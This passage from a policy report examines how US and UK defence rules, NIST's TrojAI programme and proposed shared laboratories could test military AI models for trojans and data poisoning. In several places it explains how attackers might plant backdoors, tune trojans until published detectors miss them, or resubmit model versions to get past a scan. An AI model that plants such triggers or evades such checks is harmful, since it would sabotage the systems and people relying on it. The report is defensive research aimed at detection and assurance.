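The section also requires a report to the armed services committees. The department must assess the risks from AI software that its staff use with or without permission, including models from companies based in "foreign countries of concern". These presumably include the Chinese coding models that Booz Allen tested. The department must also identify gaps in its defences against threats specific to AI.

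The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers data poisoning, along with insider threats, counterfeit parts and deliberate tampering. It requires the department to develop a security framework and then change its procurement rules so that contractors must follow it. The definition of what needs protecting is unusually thorough. It includes the weights, the training data, the source code and the software that developers use to check whether a model is trustworthy, so the framework also has to cover tampering with trojan detectors.

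The duties fall on companies that have a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host its AI. They would cover the contractor that fine-tuned the vehicle recogniser, but not the publisher of the base model if the contractor simply downloaded it from a public repository. The contractor could secure its own copy, but it couldn't pass the duties on to a publisher with which it has no agreement, or supply training data it never had.

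Section 1513 also steers the department's attention towards "the most highly capable artificial intelligence systems". Those are the systems that foreign intelligence services most want to steal, but a small recognition model that helps to select targets could be very attractive to a saboteur even if it's worth little to a thief. The framework has to be proportional to the risk of tampering as well as theft, which lets the department take the risk to such a system seriously if it chooses to.

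The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Defense Department to assess every "major" AI system using a standard framework. A team led by the department's chief AI officer must first write that framework, including performance standards, documentation requirements, testing procedures and security requirements. The section doesn't mention trojans, poisoning or tampering, so whether the assessments look for them will depend on what the team puts under testing and security.

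The definition of a major system would probably exclude the vehicle recogniser. To count, a system has to meet all of these conditions:

- it is part of an important information system, or affects how one works, where a compromise would do serious harm
- at least 500 people in the department use it each year
- it supports military operations, training, planning or other functions of the department.

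A recogniser that serves 60 analysts fails the second condition, however dangerous its mistakes would be. A language model that summarises reports for thousands of staff would probably qualify. The number of users is a sensible guide to how much work would stop if a system failed, but a poor guide to how much harm a trojan could do in one system at one moment. Systems with fewer users are exempt from the compulsory assessment, but the team must also write guidelines for evaluating other models, which could still cover them.

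| Deadline | What is due | Section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June 2026 | Assessment team in place | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | Department-wide AI cybersecurity policy | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Progress update on the procurement framework | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report on risks and gaps | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Offices chosen to lead on each type of AI application | 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | Standard assessment framework | 1533 |
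| 1 January 2028 | Assessment of all major systems | 1533 |
| None | The procurement framework itself | 1513 |

The first four deadlines have passed. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the department met them, because the reports and briefings go to congressional committees and none of the three sections requires the department to publish them. The procurement framework has no due date, although it is the part that would bind contractors and the only one of the three that mentions data poisoning.

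### The administration's directives

On 9 January 2026, three weeks after the act became law, the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy with different priorities. The memorandum calls for the latest commercial models to be available to the department's forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them (Department of War, 2026). It lists authorisations to operate, and testing and certification, among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

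The memorandum says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model won't behave as its users intend. Its unclassified text does not address trojans, backdoors or poisoned data, but it may not be the whole policy because the memorandum also has a classified annex.

The board can't use its waiver power to set aside the duties that Congress imposed in December 2025, though the details of those duties have yet to be written. It may well be able to waive steps that exist only in department instructions, such as parts of the authorisation process.

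The timetables for deployment and assessment don't match well either. If the 30-day target is met, a model released today would enter service in early November 2026. The team writing the standard assessment framework has until June 2027 to finish, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A new language model could therefore be in daily use for more than a year before anyone has to assess it under that framework. The ordinary authorisation process still applies in the meantime, unless the board waives part of it.

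President Trump signed a broader directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It is addressed to the heads of the defence, intelligence and other national security agencies, and replaces the Biden administration's equivalent memorandum, NSM-25. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs them to bring in the most advanced models quickly, from several vendors, and to assure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable".

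Its most relevant provision for trojans concerns changes to a system in service. Agencies have to ensure that neither a company nor anyone else can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on. This would support a contract that fixes the version of a language model on a vendor's servers. A trojan is a way to degrade a system without approval, so the provision covers the harm. But to comply, an agency also needs to find out whether a model already has a trojan when it arrives, and the fact sheet doesn't describe how to do this.

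The directive also orders a new version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's January 2023 policy on autonomous weapons. The department's AI guide already refers programmes to that policy when they plan how to verify and validate a model. For the vehicle recogniser, the new version would matter most if the army let the drone act without an analyst.

### The intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies have their own AI rules, and more are still being developed. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* is a policy statement with no legal force of its own. According to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the plan calls for an Intelligence Community Standard on AI Assurance. This would sit under Intelligence Community Directive 505, the agencies' general directive on AI.

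Unlike the defence department's strategy, the plan mentions poisoning. According to a passage quoted in CyberScoop, AI systems should be able to detect shifts in their own performance and warn of attacks such as data poisoning. That would help against poisoning that makes a model worse in general, but would help little against a dormant trojan.

In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was working on a policy framework and standards for AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). The stated purpose was to speed up adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other uses. The framework and standards may or may not include the assurance standard that the plan asked for.

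The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to produce guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign states. Most of the section is about theft, but the guidance must also cover sabotage and points in the supply chain where an adversary could damage a system's integrity. A trojan in a widely used base model fits that description. The section sets no deadline, lets the NSA issue the guidance in classified form, and does not require anyone to follow it.

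The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* applies to publicly available models that intelligence agencies host on classified systems. It calls for testing standards that account for risk and for secure environments in which to evaluate the models. These agencies are in a position much like that of a buyer who has downloaded a model of uncertain origin and would need a secure environment to run a trojan detector on it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee reported to the Senate in May 2026, has further provisions on AI standards.

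### Britain's directive on dependable AI

Britain's main requirements are in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal rulebook, and all ministry staff must apply this one at every stage, from the first idea for a system to its disposal. It doesn't bind suppliers directly, but the ministry expects them to share the work of meeting it.

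The vehicle recogniser would certainly be covered, because the publication lists object recognition in surveillance systems as its first example of what is in scope. The publication sets no minimum number of users. Decision-support tools are also in scope, and these should include a language model that summarises reports for commanders.

Common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, are out of scope when the material they produce carries little risk. This exemption is questionable for trojans, because an assistant that drafts unimportant memos may still have access to important files, and a trojan could make it misuse that access. The ministry's separate security rules would still apply, but the assistant might never go through the checks designed for AI.

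The ministry chose not to provide a "dependability scale". Confidence in a system must be in proportion to how much people rely on it, and the people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is good enough, a role similar to that of the American authorising official. A programme that can't meet a requirement may depart from it if it assesses and manages the additional risk.

Some of the requirements serve a wider purpose but would also help against a trojan. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or drone that uses AI, it must identify how military conditions differ from those the designer had in mind, and then test the AI for them. The publication emphasises the presence of an adversary who wants the system to fail. A thorough test team would therefore put patches and unusual objects in front of the camera.

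Under another provision, if AI advises an operator, as the intelligence summariser does, the programme should identify other sources of the same information to understand how much the AI influences decisions. A conventional search tool running alongside the summariser would be one such source.

The UK Ministry of Defence also wants programmes to adopt civilian standards where they can and to check for new ones, including optional ones, because the technology is changing quickly. Its primary software standard, Defence Standard 00-055, covers safety. Safety engineers usually ask how often a component fails under expected conditions, and a trojan can be designed to cause no failures under those conditions.

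### The instruments compared

The table lists the main instruments. "Binding" refers only to an instrument's own text, because several instruments require someone to write a further rule that may bind other people.

| Instrument | Is it binding, and on whom? | Threats related to trojans | Test | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US defence AI cybersecurity guide (2025) | No, but it supports a binding authorisation process | Poisoned data, backdoor triggers, compromised hardware and products | Software scans and security tests, plus AI scanning tools from a catalogue | None in the main text; the authorising official decides |
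| Section 1512 (2025) | Yes, on the defence department | Tampering, supply chain attacks, malicious model files | The department must set testing standards | None |
| Section 1513 (2025) | Yes, on the department, and on contractors once procurement rules change | Data poisoning, tampering, insiders, counterfeit parts | None specified | None |
| Section 1533 (2025) | Yes, on the department | None | Assessment of major systems by January 2028 | None yet; the framework must include performance standards |
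| Section 6601 (2025) | Yes, on the NSA, which must write guidance | Sabotage and supply chain compromise by foreign states | None | None |
| Department of War AI strategy (2026) | Yes, on the department | None in the unclassified text | None for trojans | None for trojans |
| NSPM-11 (2026), as the fact sheet describes it | Yes, on national security agencies | Unapproved modification or degradation | Assurance that systems are robust and controllable | None given |
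| AI Action Plan (2025) | No | Data poisoning | Calls for an assurance standard | None given |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, on UK defence ministry staff | Security challenges unique to AI | Tests of civilian robotic systems for military conditions | No dependability scale; risk owners decide |

### The missing trojan test

The people who write American defence policy know about trojans. The defence department's guide explains how a poisoned model responds to a trigger, and Congress included data poisoning in the law on procurement. The guide describes the threat most clearly, but it is only advisory. The sections of the act are binding but use broader terms such as "tampering" and "supply chain attacks".

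Several of the instruments require some kind of testing, but the four sections of the act in the table and the main text of the guide do not require anyone to analyse a model's weights or search for a trigger. A programme could submit a complete file without doing either, though it could choose to do both and include the results as evidence.

Suppose an authorising official has to decide whether to approve two vehicle recognisers from different contractors. The first comes with a report from an independent laboratory, whose detector caught 90 of 100 trojaned reference models and found nothing in this one. The second comes with a software bill of materials, a clean vulnerability scan and good accuracy figures. A sensible official would have more confidence in the first. But unless the department's tool catalogue or some other rule requires a trojan scan, the official could approve the second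 as well, and the first contractor would have paid for a scan its competitor didn't need.

The texts in the table don't set a minimum detection rate for trojan tests, a limit on false alarms, or a maximum attack success rate after treatment. The numbers they do contain, such as the 500 users in Section 1533 and the 30 days in the AI strategy, concern other things. A classified annex or a programme's own contract could set such thresholds.

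There is a reasonable argument for leaving out numerical thresholds. A detector's results depend heavily on the type of model and trigger, as the TrojAI rounds showed. If a rule required detectors to catch 90% of trojans without specifying which trojans, a contractor could comply by testing against easy ones. A fixed figure might also stay in force after the attacks it was based on were out of date. The British approach requires evidence to match the degree of reliance, which at least avoids applying one number to both a targeting aid and a human resources tool.

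The weakness of that approach is that it depends on who makes the decision. Two officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either breaking a rule. An official under pressure to field a model within 30 days will find it hard to insist on a test that no rule requires.

A rule could require a trojan scan without setting a pass mark. The contractor or laboratory would have to disclose the detector's error rates and how it measured them, and the official would still make the decision. Under Sections 1512 and 1533, the department could add such a rule to its cybersecurity policy or assessment framework without a change in the law.

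## How could one standard test serve many military users?

If a rule required a trojan scan, whoever ran it would need detectors and reference models suited to each kind of system. An army, a navy and an allied force that buy the same model could each set up a laboratory and repeat the work, or they could share one laboratory and accept its results. The closest thing so far to a shared laboratory is the system NIST built to test TrojAI's detectors.

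### How NIST tested the detectors

A research team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and uploaded it to Google Drive. NIST's computer checked for new files about every ten minutes, because security policy allowed no incoming connections. It copied each container onto a virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated inside a larger one. The detector then ran without an internet connection on models the team had never seen. NIST posted the scores on a public web page.

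The isolation protected NIST, which was running uninspected programs on government machines. It also stopped a detector from sending out information about the hidden models. According to Reese and colleagues, NIST did not send those models to the teams because people might have studied them by hand, and the programme aimed to develop detectors that work without human help. Running the detectors at NIST slowed debugging, since research software often needs its author nearby. NIST therefore supplied a template and a small extra server where teams could first try a container on a few models.

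Every detector in the official results had to offer the same two functions, one to judge a single model and one to retrain the detector on a new collection of similar models. A shared laboratory could use the retraining function to adapt an old detector to a new type of vehicle recogniser without help from the detector's developers.

For most rounds, NIST divided its reference models into three sets. It published the training set so that teams could build their detectors. It kept the test set hidden, but teams saw their scores on it and could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, so they could improve those scores by trial and error. NIST used the holdout set, also hidden, to check for this. Over time it published fewer training models, and in some later rounds only one clean model and one trojaned one. A laboratory that receives an unfamiliar type of model would also have few examples to work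 from.

NIST's 19,264 reference models, about half of them trojaned, cover some types of model far better than others:

| Type of model | Rounds | Reference models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text tasks, such as judging reviews | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

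Language models make up 1% of the collection, and the largest has nine billion weights.

When NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, teams learned to cap their probabilities to reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. This improved their scores but did not help them find more trojans. The later switch to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models, removed that incentive.

### From scoring detectors to clearing models

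TrojAI measured how well detectors worked by testing them on models whose history NIST knew. A service that clears models doesn't know a model's history, so it has to judge the model using detectors that have already been measured.

ROC-AUC cannot be used to judge a single model, so the laboratory has to fix an alarm threshold in advance and measure how many trojaned and clean models fall on each side of it. Calibrated probabilities would also be useful, but a detector calibrated on a collection in which half the models had trojans would greatly exaggerate the risk in ordinary purchases.

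NIST had to hide its test models from the teams, whereas a clearing service has to protect the vendor's weights from theft and hide its own detectors from the vendor. Virtual machines with no network connection would help with both, but Google Drive would not be secure enough for a targeting model.

A vendor should also get much less feedback than a research team. Suppose a detector misses 10% of an attacker's trojans, and the attacker submits ten versions of a model, each with a different trojan. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

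$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The service should therefore count every attempt, return little more than a pass or an alarm, and investigate the first alarm before accepting another version. An honest vendor whose system triggers a false alarm needs a way to appeal, such as a review by a second laboratory with different detectors.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, takes in volunteers' models instead of detectors and scores them on unseen data. Its first three tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks measure how well a model performs, so a trojaned model could score very well. However, the same kind of closed test environment could also run trojan detectors.

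### The common core

In a workable design, the laboratory would run a core test once for each set of weights, identified by hash. This test would include inspecting the files and architecture, checking the base model's origin, and scanning both the base model and the finished one. The laboratory would use at least two detectors that work on different principles.

The laboratory would also need to agree with its users on a few threat profiles. Each profile describes what an attacker can do, and so determines which trojans the laboratory plants in its reference models.

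| Threat profile | What the attacker can do | What the laboratory plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider | Publish poisoned data or models | Trojans from small amounts of poisoned data, including unreliable ones |
| Dishonest supplier | Control the training and edit the weights | Trojans that their makers have tuned against known detectors |
| State with access to the supply chain | Tamper with the model and the chip or updates | The same trojans, plus some that need altered hardware |

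*Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) says that a fair comparison of risk needs a uniform attack budget, meaning that every simulated attacker may poison the same share of the data. It also says that testers should choose target labels at random, because some labels are easier to attack than others. Otherwise one supplier's model could look safer because its tester happened to pick a hard label.

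A risk tier describes how much harm a failure could do. It determines how strong the evidence has to be. If a detector catches all $n$ trojaned reference models, the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least a share $d$ of such trojans, provided that

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln d}$$

| Risk tier | Example of use | Catch rate to demonstrate | Trojaned reference models needed, with no misses |
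| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Drafting routine memos | 90% | 29 |
| Medium | Helping analysts sort imagery | 95% | 59 |
| High | Helping to choose targets | 99% | 299 |

These thresholds are only illustrative, but testing at the high tier would take more trojaned models than all the language models TrojAI built, both clean and trojaned, and the laboratory would need a separate set for each threat profile. If a detector misses even one model, the test needs a larger set. Few current detectors seem likely to reach 99%, so high-risk uses would still depend heavily on safeguards outside the model.

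The tier depends on how a model is used, because the same language model may draft memos in one office and summarise intelligence in another. The laboratory should test the model to the highest tier that any planned use requires.

### Local tests and a report that travels

Each user would still test the whole system with its own sensors, hardware and operators. The laboratory can't do this once for everyone, because a painted patch that shows clearly on one drone's camera may be blurred on another's. If the core test recovers a possible trigger, every user should try it in local trials.

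A second user needs enough detail in the laboratory's report to judge whether to accept the core result or disagree with it. Besides the error rates, alarm threshold and types of trigger that any clean result needs, the report should give the hash, the threat profile, the number of earlier versions the supplier submitted, and an expiry date. An authorising official could not assess the result from a certificate marked only "passed".

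The laboratory must keep its reference models, detectors and thresholds secret. If detector developers get hold of the reference models, they can tune their detectors to them, and the measured catch rate will be too high. If attackers get hold of the detectors and thresholds, they can tune their trojans to pass. To reduce the first risk, the laboratory could replace a third of the reference models each year and publish the retired ones for researchers. To reduce the risk from attackers, it would have to change the detectors themselves, or choose a few at random from a larger stock for each submission.

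### When does a change void the result?

The safest rule is that any change to the weights voids the scan of the finished model. The rest of the evidence may survive.

| Change | Core result | What the user or laboratory repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New user, same weights | Stands | Local tests |
| New camera, chip or surrounding software | Stands | Local tests |
| Compression to fit a smaller chip | Scan void | Scan, local tests |
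| Fine-tuning | Scan void, but base-model checks stand | Audit of the new data, scan, local tests |
| Different base model | Void | Everything |
| New type of attack | Stands only for the trojans it covered | Scan with detectors for the new attack |

A small change to a model can still be harmful. Researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida planted the software half of their hardware trojan by changing the weights of at most three neurons. A rule that let small changes through, for example when fine-tuning altered less than 1% of the weights, would be convenient but could miss such a change.

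A new scan can be faster than the original because the laboratory can start with the difference between the new weights and the cleared ones. It still has to scan the whole new model, since that difference would not show a trojan that the core test missed.

### One model, three users

Suppose the shared laboratory has scanned version 1.0 of the army's vehicle recogniser, using a detector that caught 90 of 100 trojaned reference models. The army runs its own drone trials and puts the recogniser into service. A navy and an ally then ask to use it.

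The navy wants to spot vehicles on landing craft, so it fine-tunes the recogniser on 15,000 frames of its own footage. The new weights have a new hash, and the scan of version 1.0 no longer applies. The checks on the base model and the army's frames still apply, so the navy's analysts have to check only the new frames.

The laboratory can also fine-tune its 200 existing reference models on the navy's frames, instead of building new ones, and measure their trojans again. Some trojans will probably be weaker, as happened with the US traffic sign model when researchers adapted it to Swedish signs. If the detector now catches 76 of 100, the navy's report has to give a catch rate of 67% to 83%, not the army's higher figure. The navy can accept that rate, ask for another detector, or add safeguards.

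Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the American services label and store their data differently, and that a US defence testing manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. If the navy's test images use different categories from the army's, someone has to convert them before testing can start. A common labelling format would save time, although it is unrelated to trojans.

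The ally uses version 1.0 unchanged. It computes the hash and finds that it matches the one in the report, so it has no technical reason to repeat the scan. But its drone has a different camera, and its software uses the recogniser to decide where that camera points. If a trojan hides a tank, the camera may turn away before anyone sees the tank. The ally therefore needs new local trials and places the system in a higher risk tier, for which 90 out of 100 may not be good enough.

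An ally also has to decide whether to trust a foreign laboratory. It can check the laboratory's competence with a blind test. For example, the ally builds 40 models, plants trojans in 20, and sends all 40 without saying which are which. If the laboratory flags 18 of the 20 trojaned models, its catch rate on the ally's trojans is probably between 70% and 97%. The ally should also count false alarms, since a laboratory could catch every trojan by flagging all 40 models.

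A blind test is weak evidence that a laboratory is honest. The country that supplies the recogniser could plant a trojan in it, and a laboratory under that country's control could score perfectly on the 40 models and still conceal that its detector had flagged version 1.0. An ally worried about this has to scan the weights itself, or send its own detector in a software container and watch the laboratory run it.

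| | Army | Navy | Ally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Version 1.0 | Fine-tuned from version 1.0 | Version 1.0 |
| Core scan | First run | New scan, with adapted reference models | Accepts it after a blind test, or runs its own |
| Data audit | All 40,000 army frames | 15,000 new frames | Accepts the army's |
| Local trials | Own drone and analysts | Ship-launched drone and naval analysts | New camera and automatic pointing |
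| Main doubt | Trojans outside the threat profile | Lower catch rate after fine-tuning | The supplier country itself |

### Shared testing in practice

American agencies have been trying to share AI testing for years. In 2020 Shipp and colleagues described a working group on attacks on AI that brought together defence and intelligence bodies, partly to avoid duplicating work. In 2022 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center announced a contract for AI testing that any part of the Defense Department could use. A shared contract lets many offices hire the same testers, but it does not require them to accept each other's results.

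The largest recent effort is a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that on 11 March the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for proposals. Officials want a harness (the software and methods for running tests) that several programmes can use with any vendor's AI. It has to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on machines with no outside connection.

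Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) describes a standard architecture into which testers could plug any contractor's AI. This resembles NIST's arrangement for TrojAI in several respects. Officials also want to know whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, and that comparison would suit the trials where testers give analysts false labels. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, suppliers have to make the benchmarks resistant to gaming and use open models to set fair baselines.

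The harness's closest feature to a trojan test is automated red-teaming, which sends a model hostile prompts and known attack patterns. This could expose a model that is easy to jailbreak, but it would find a trojan only if one of the prompts contained the trigger. To look for trojans in other ways, the harness would need access to the weights and an interface for adding detectors. Proposals were due on 24 March, and no award seems to have been announced since.

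Other agencies have looked for their own tools. A month before MYSTIC DEPOT, the Defense Intelligence Agency used its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) to ask industry for ideas on a separate testing capability, and gave companies one week to reply.

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has got further with accreditation. In August 2024 its director announced a pilot called AGAIM, which aimed to set a government standard for assessing computer vision models (DefenseScoop, 2024). By May 2026, ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) was reporting a "computer vision model accreditation campaign", apparently a continuation of the pilot. Companies can put an algorithm through a 90-day process, and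 accreditation could help them win contracts.

That incentive matters because a contractor who pays for a good scan needs some reward for it. But NGA (2024) defines accreditation as an evaluation of how a programme develops and tests models, and how robust those methods are. A contractor could follow excellent procedures and still start from a base model that somebody else had poisoned. NGA could close that gap by requiring a scan of the weights and measured error rates.

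Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer writing for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, points out that each American service sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and attack scenarios for testing. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy doesn't have to consider the Air Force's evidence when it adapts the model to ship turbines.

He proposes a joint board with three tiers of certification:

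| Tier | Examples | Process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries, office automation | Automated certification within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence analysis aids, logistics, predictive maintenance | 15-day review by a second service of the first service's result |
| 3 | Targeting, autonomous weapons, combat systems | Full assurance case, judged by a joint authority |

An AI bill of materials would accompany the model from one service to another. Courtney's version lists the model's components and includes the results of mandatory security tests for threats such as data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained parts. It also records the rights to use each component, so that a navy can see whether the army's licence covers the navy's use. This document would be a good place for the laboratory's report.

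Tier 1 is the weak point for trojans. A chatbot that passes automated checks in 72 hours may have the same weights as an intelligence aid in tier 2, and an office assistant may have access to sensitive files. Running detectors on a large language model within 72 hours may also be impractical. Scanning each model as deeply as its highest-tier planned use requires, and reusing the result for lower tiers, would make tier 1 safer without slowing it down much.

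Reese and colleagues recommend either an AI red team or a certification body. A red team tries to defeat a system in any way it can, while a certification body applies the same procedure to every model. A shared laboratory would benefit from having both, because the red team could build trojans that beat the current detectors and the certifiers could add those trojans to the hidden reference models.

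| Scheme | Status in October 2026 | Closest thing to a trojan test | Who would share the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYSTIC DEPOT | Proposals closed in March | Automated red-teaming | US defence and intelligence programmes |
| NGA accreditation | 90-day campaign open to companies | Review of development and test methods | Users of geospatial AI in US national security |
| Courtney's three tiers | Proposal | Tests for poisoning and for tampered pre-trained parts | US military services |
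| TrojAI's red team or certification body | Recommendation | Rigorous testing before critical use | Left to each organisation |

### What sharing would save

Military users can save testing time by sharing one core test. If the core test takes 60 working days and each user's local tests take 15, ten users need 750 days in total when they work separately and 210 when they share the core test. The saving shrinks when users modify the model. If five of the ten fine-tune it and each must run a new 30-day scan, the total rises to 360 days, still less than half the time needed without sharing.

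Sharing would also prevent some contradictory verdicts. If ten users test the same clean model separately, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance that at least one raises an alarm. The others then have to work out whether that user has found a trojan that their own tests missed.

A common test would also make suppliers easier to compare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that formal benchmarks would help the US defence department screen out weak systems before buying. Trojan test results, though, are comparable only when laboratories use the same threat profile. A clean scan from a detector that caught 95% of easy trojans may be weaker evidence than one from a detector that caught 80% of hard ones, so a buyer who sees only the percentages could prefer the wrong report.

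Pooling reference models may be the most valuable part of a shared test, because few buyers could afford to build hundreds of trojaned models for every architecture. TrojAI produced another 28,235 models that it did not use in its official sets. More than half come from a single round on product and film reviews, and NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* release warns users not to regard the unused models as high quality. They are still useful for some purposes. SEI researchers, for example, used rejected models to study weak trojans.

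A pooled collection also has more people who could leak it. To reduce the risk, each partner could keep the answers for its own models, so that no single leak would reveal the whole answer key. The laboratory would run its detectors on everyone's models and send each partner the scores, and each partner would report only how many of its trojans the detectors caught.

### What sharing would risk

A state that wants to sabotage ten armed forces would have good reason to study a test they all use. It could download TrojAI's public training models, build its own detectors from published methods, and adjust a trojan until those detectors missed it. Keeping the reference models secret would not prevent this, but secret thresholds and a changing set of detectors would make the attacker less sure of success.

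Avoiding a standard would not help much, because separate buyers would probably rely on the same published detectors and might never learn that an attacker had evaded them. A shared laboratory can at least pay a red team to look for trojans that evade these detectors before an attacker does.

If many armed forces rely on the same test, a trojan that it misses can reach all of them. Suppose ten armed forces receive the same trojaned model, and the detector misses 10% of trojans. With one shared scan, there is a 90% chance that none of them deploys the model and a 10% chance that all of them do. With ten independent scans, there is a 65% chance that at least one deploys it, but almost no chance that all ten do.

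| | One shared scan | Ten independent scans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of forces that deploy the trojan | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one does | 10% | 65% |
| Chance that all ten do | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

The average is the same, so the choice depends on how much worse it would be for all ten systems to fail together. For allies who fight side by side, it could be far worse. However, real scans would not be independent, because TrojAI's better detectors tended to make similar mistakes. The forces would benefit most from telling one another about every alarm, since one correct alarm could protect all ten. A good compromise would be a shared core scan that uses several different kinds of detectors, plus a few users who run their own scans and report what they find.

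Differences between missions are a stronger reason to avoid a single detector than to avoid a common test. Shipp and colleagues noted in 2020 that most defences that worked well for images and spam had limited success in protecting networks. TrojAI's teams also had to do a lot of work to adapt a detector from one kind of model to another. AI testing in general has the same difficulty. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 6 October, starts from the fact that requirements and evaluation methods vary widely between fields.

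The standard should therefore specify how laboratories isolate models, measure error rates and report them, and leave the choice of trojan detectors and reference models to specialists in each type of system. An intrusion detector and a vehicle recogniser could go through the same process with almost no reference models in common. Most of the savings would come from systems that several forces use. A navy that is the only buyer of a sonar classifier would get a tested procedure and a report its allies could read, but it would still pay for the reference models itself.

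## What stands in the way of adoption?

A laboratory can scan a model only if the supplier hands over the weights, and suppliers have good commercial reasons to refuse. A training run can cost millions of dollars, and anyone who copies the weights gets the trained model for free. Details of the training data and settings could also help a competitor build a similar model.

### The US Army's bill of materials

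The US Army met resistance from industry early. In 2023 it proposed that contractors submit an AI bill of materials describing how they had trained a model and what weaknesses it might have. In August 2023, Young Bang, one of the Army's senior acquisition officials, called the idea "critical", but he dropped it in April 2024 after complaints from industry, Breaking Defense reported.

Companies worried about their intellectual property. Bang replied that the Army did not want to reverse engineer their products, only to understand the security risk. His colleague Bharat Patel wanted to know who had handled a model and whether anyone could have poisoned it, according to *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (Demarest, 2024).

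The companies' concerns were reasonable, because a full account of a model's data and training is close to a recipe for the model, and a supplier can't control who reads that account once it is in a government file. A spy who obtained it would learn which base model or dataset to attack. Suppliers would also have to pay to prepare a document that can't show whether the weights contain a trojan.

The Army decided to ask instead for a "summary card", which Bang compared to a baseball card, with some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. If researchers found a trojan in a popular base model, the card would help only if it named the base model. Adding that name and a hash would reveal far less than the full list, so it looks like a reasonable compromise.

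The Army also planned to retrain and validate outside models in its own environment, Project Linchpin, which moves much of the work and cost from the supplier to the Army. By September 2024, the Army was preparing to require ordinary software bills of materials but still had no formal policy for AI, according to Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* (2024).

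A more recent proposal in Congress is much stricter. Bynum (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed amending the annual defence bill to bar the Defense Department from buying anything that uses AI unless the contractor supplies a bill of materials. This document would list each model's origin and lineage, and each dataset's supplier, country of origin and processing history. The contractor would have to provide an updated copy within 48 hours of a request.

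Bynum's text also addresses the worry about leaks by calling for strict access controls and secure storage. But it makes no exception for low-risk products, so a firm selling an office scheduling tool would have the same paperwork as one selling a targeting aid. That seems likely to bring back the objections that defeated the Army's plan.

### Models behind an interface

A vendor that offers its model only through an interface would have to let a laboratory scan the weights on its premises, and it may reasonably refuse if the inspector is also a competitor. Project Linchpin, for example, gave one of its first contracts for AI-vetting tools to Booz Allen, which sells AI services itself. Vendors would find a government laboratory easier to accept.

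The US military has more bargaining power with vendors than it has used here. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days, so that vendors' usage policies can't limit lawful military applications. A similar order could give an independent laboratory the right to inspect the weights, but the memorandum's unclassified text contains no such requirement. Some vendors might refuse such a clause, and soldiers would then lose access to a good model.

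### What the contracts allow

Even a buyer who has a model's weights may not have the right to test them properly. To measure how well a detector works, a laboratory has to copy the base model and plant trojans in the copies. Courtney notes that the US services often buy AI on commercial licences, which can restrict use to a particular programme, user or environment. The licences of some popular published models also forbid commercial use. A shared laboratory might need a lawyer to read each contract before testing.

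His remedy is a standard clause in new contracts that would let every part of the department use, modify, test and redeploy a model. The clause would not change existing contracts, so officials would have to renegotiate the important ones.

Courtney also finds that each service buys AI in a different way, which makes a common trojan test harder to introduce:

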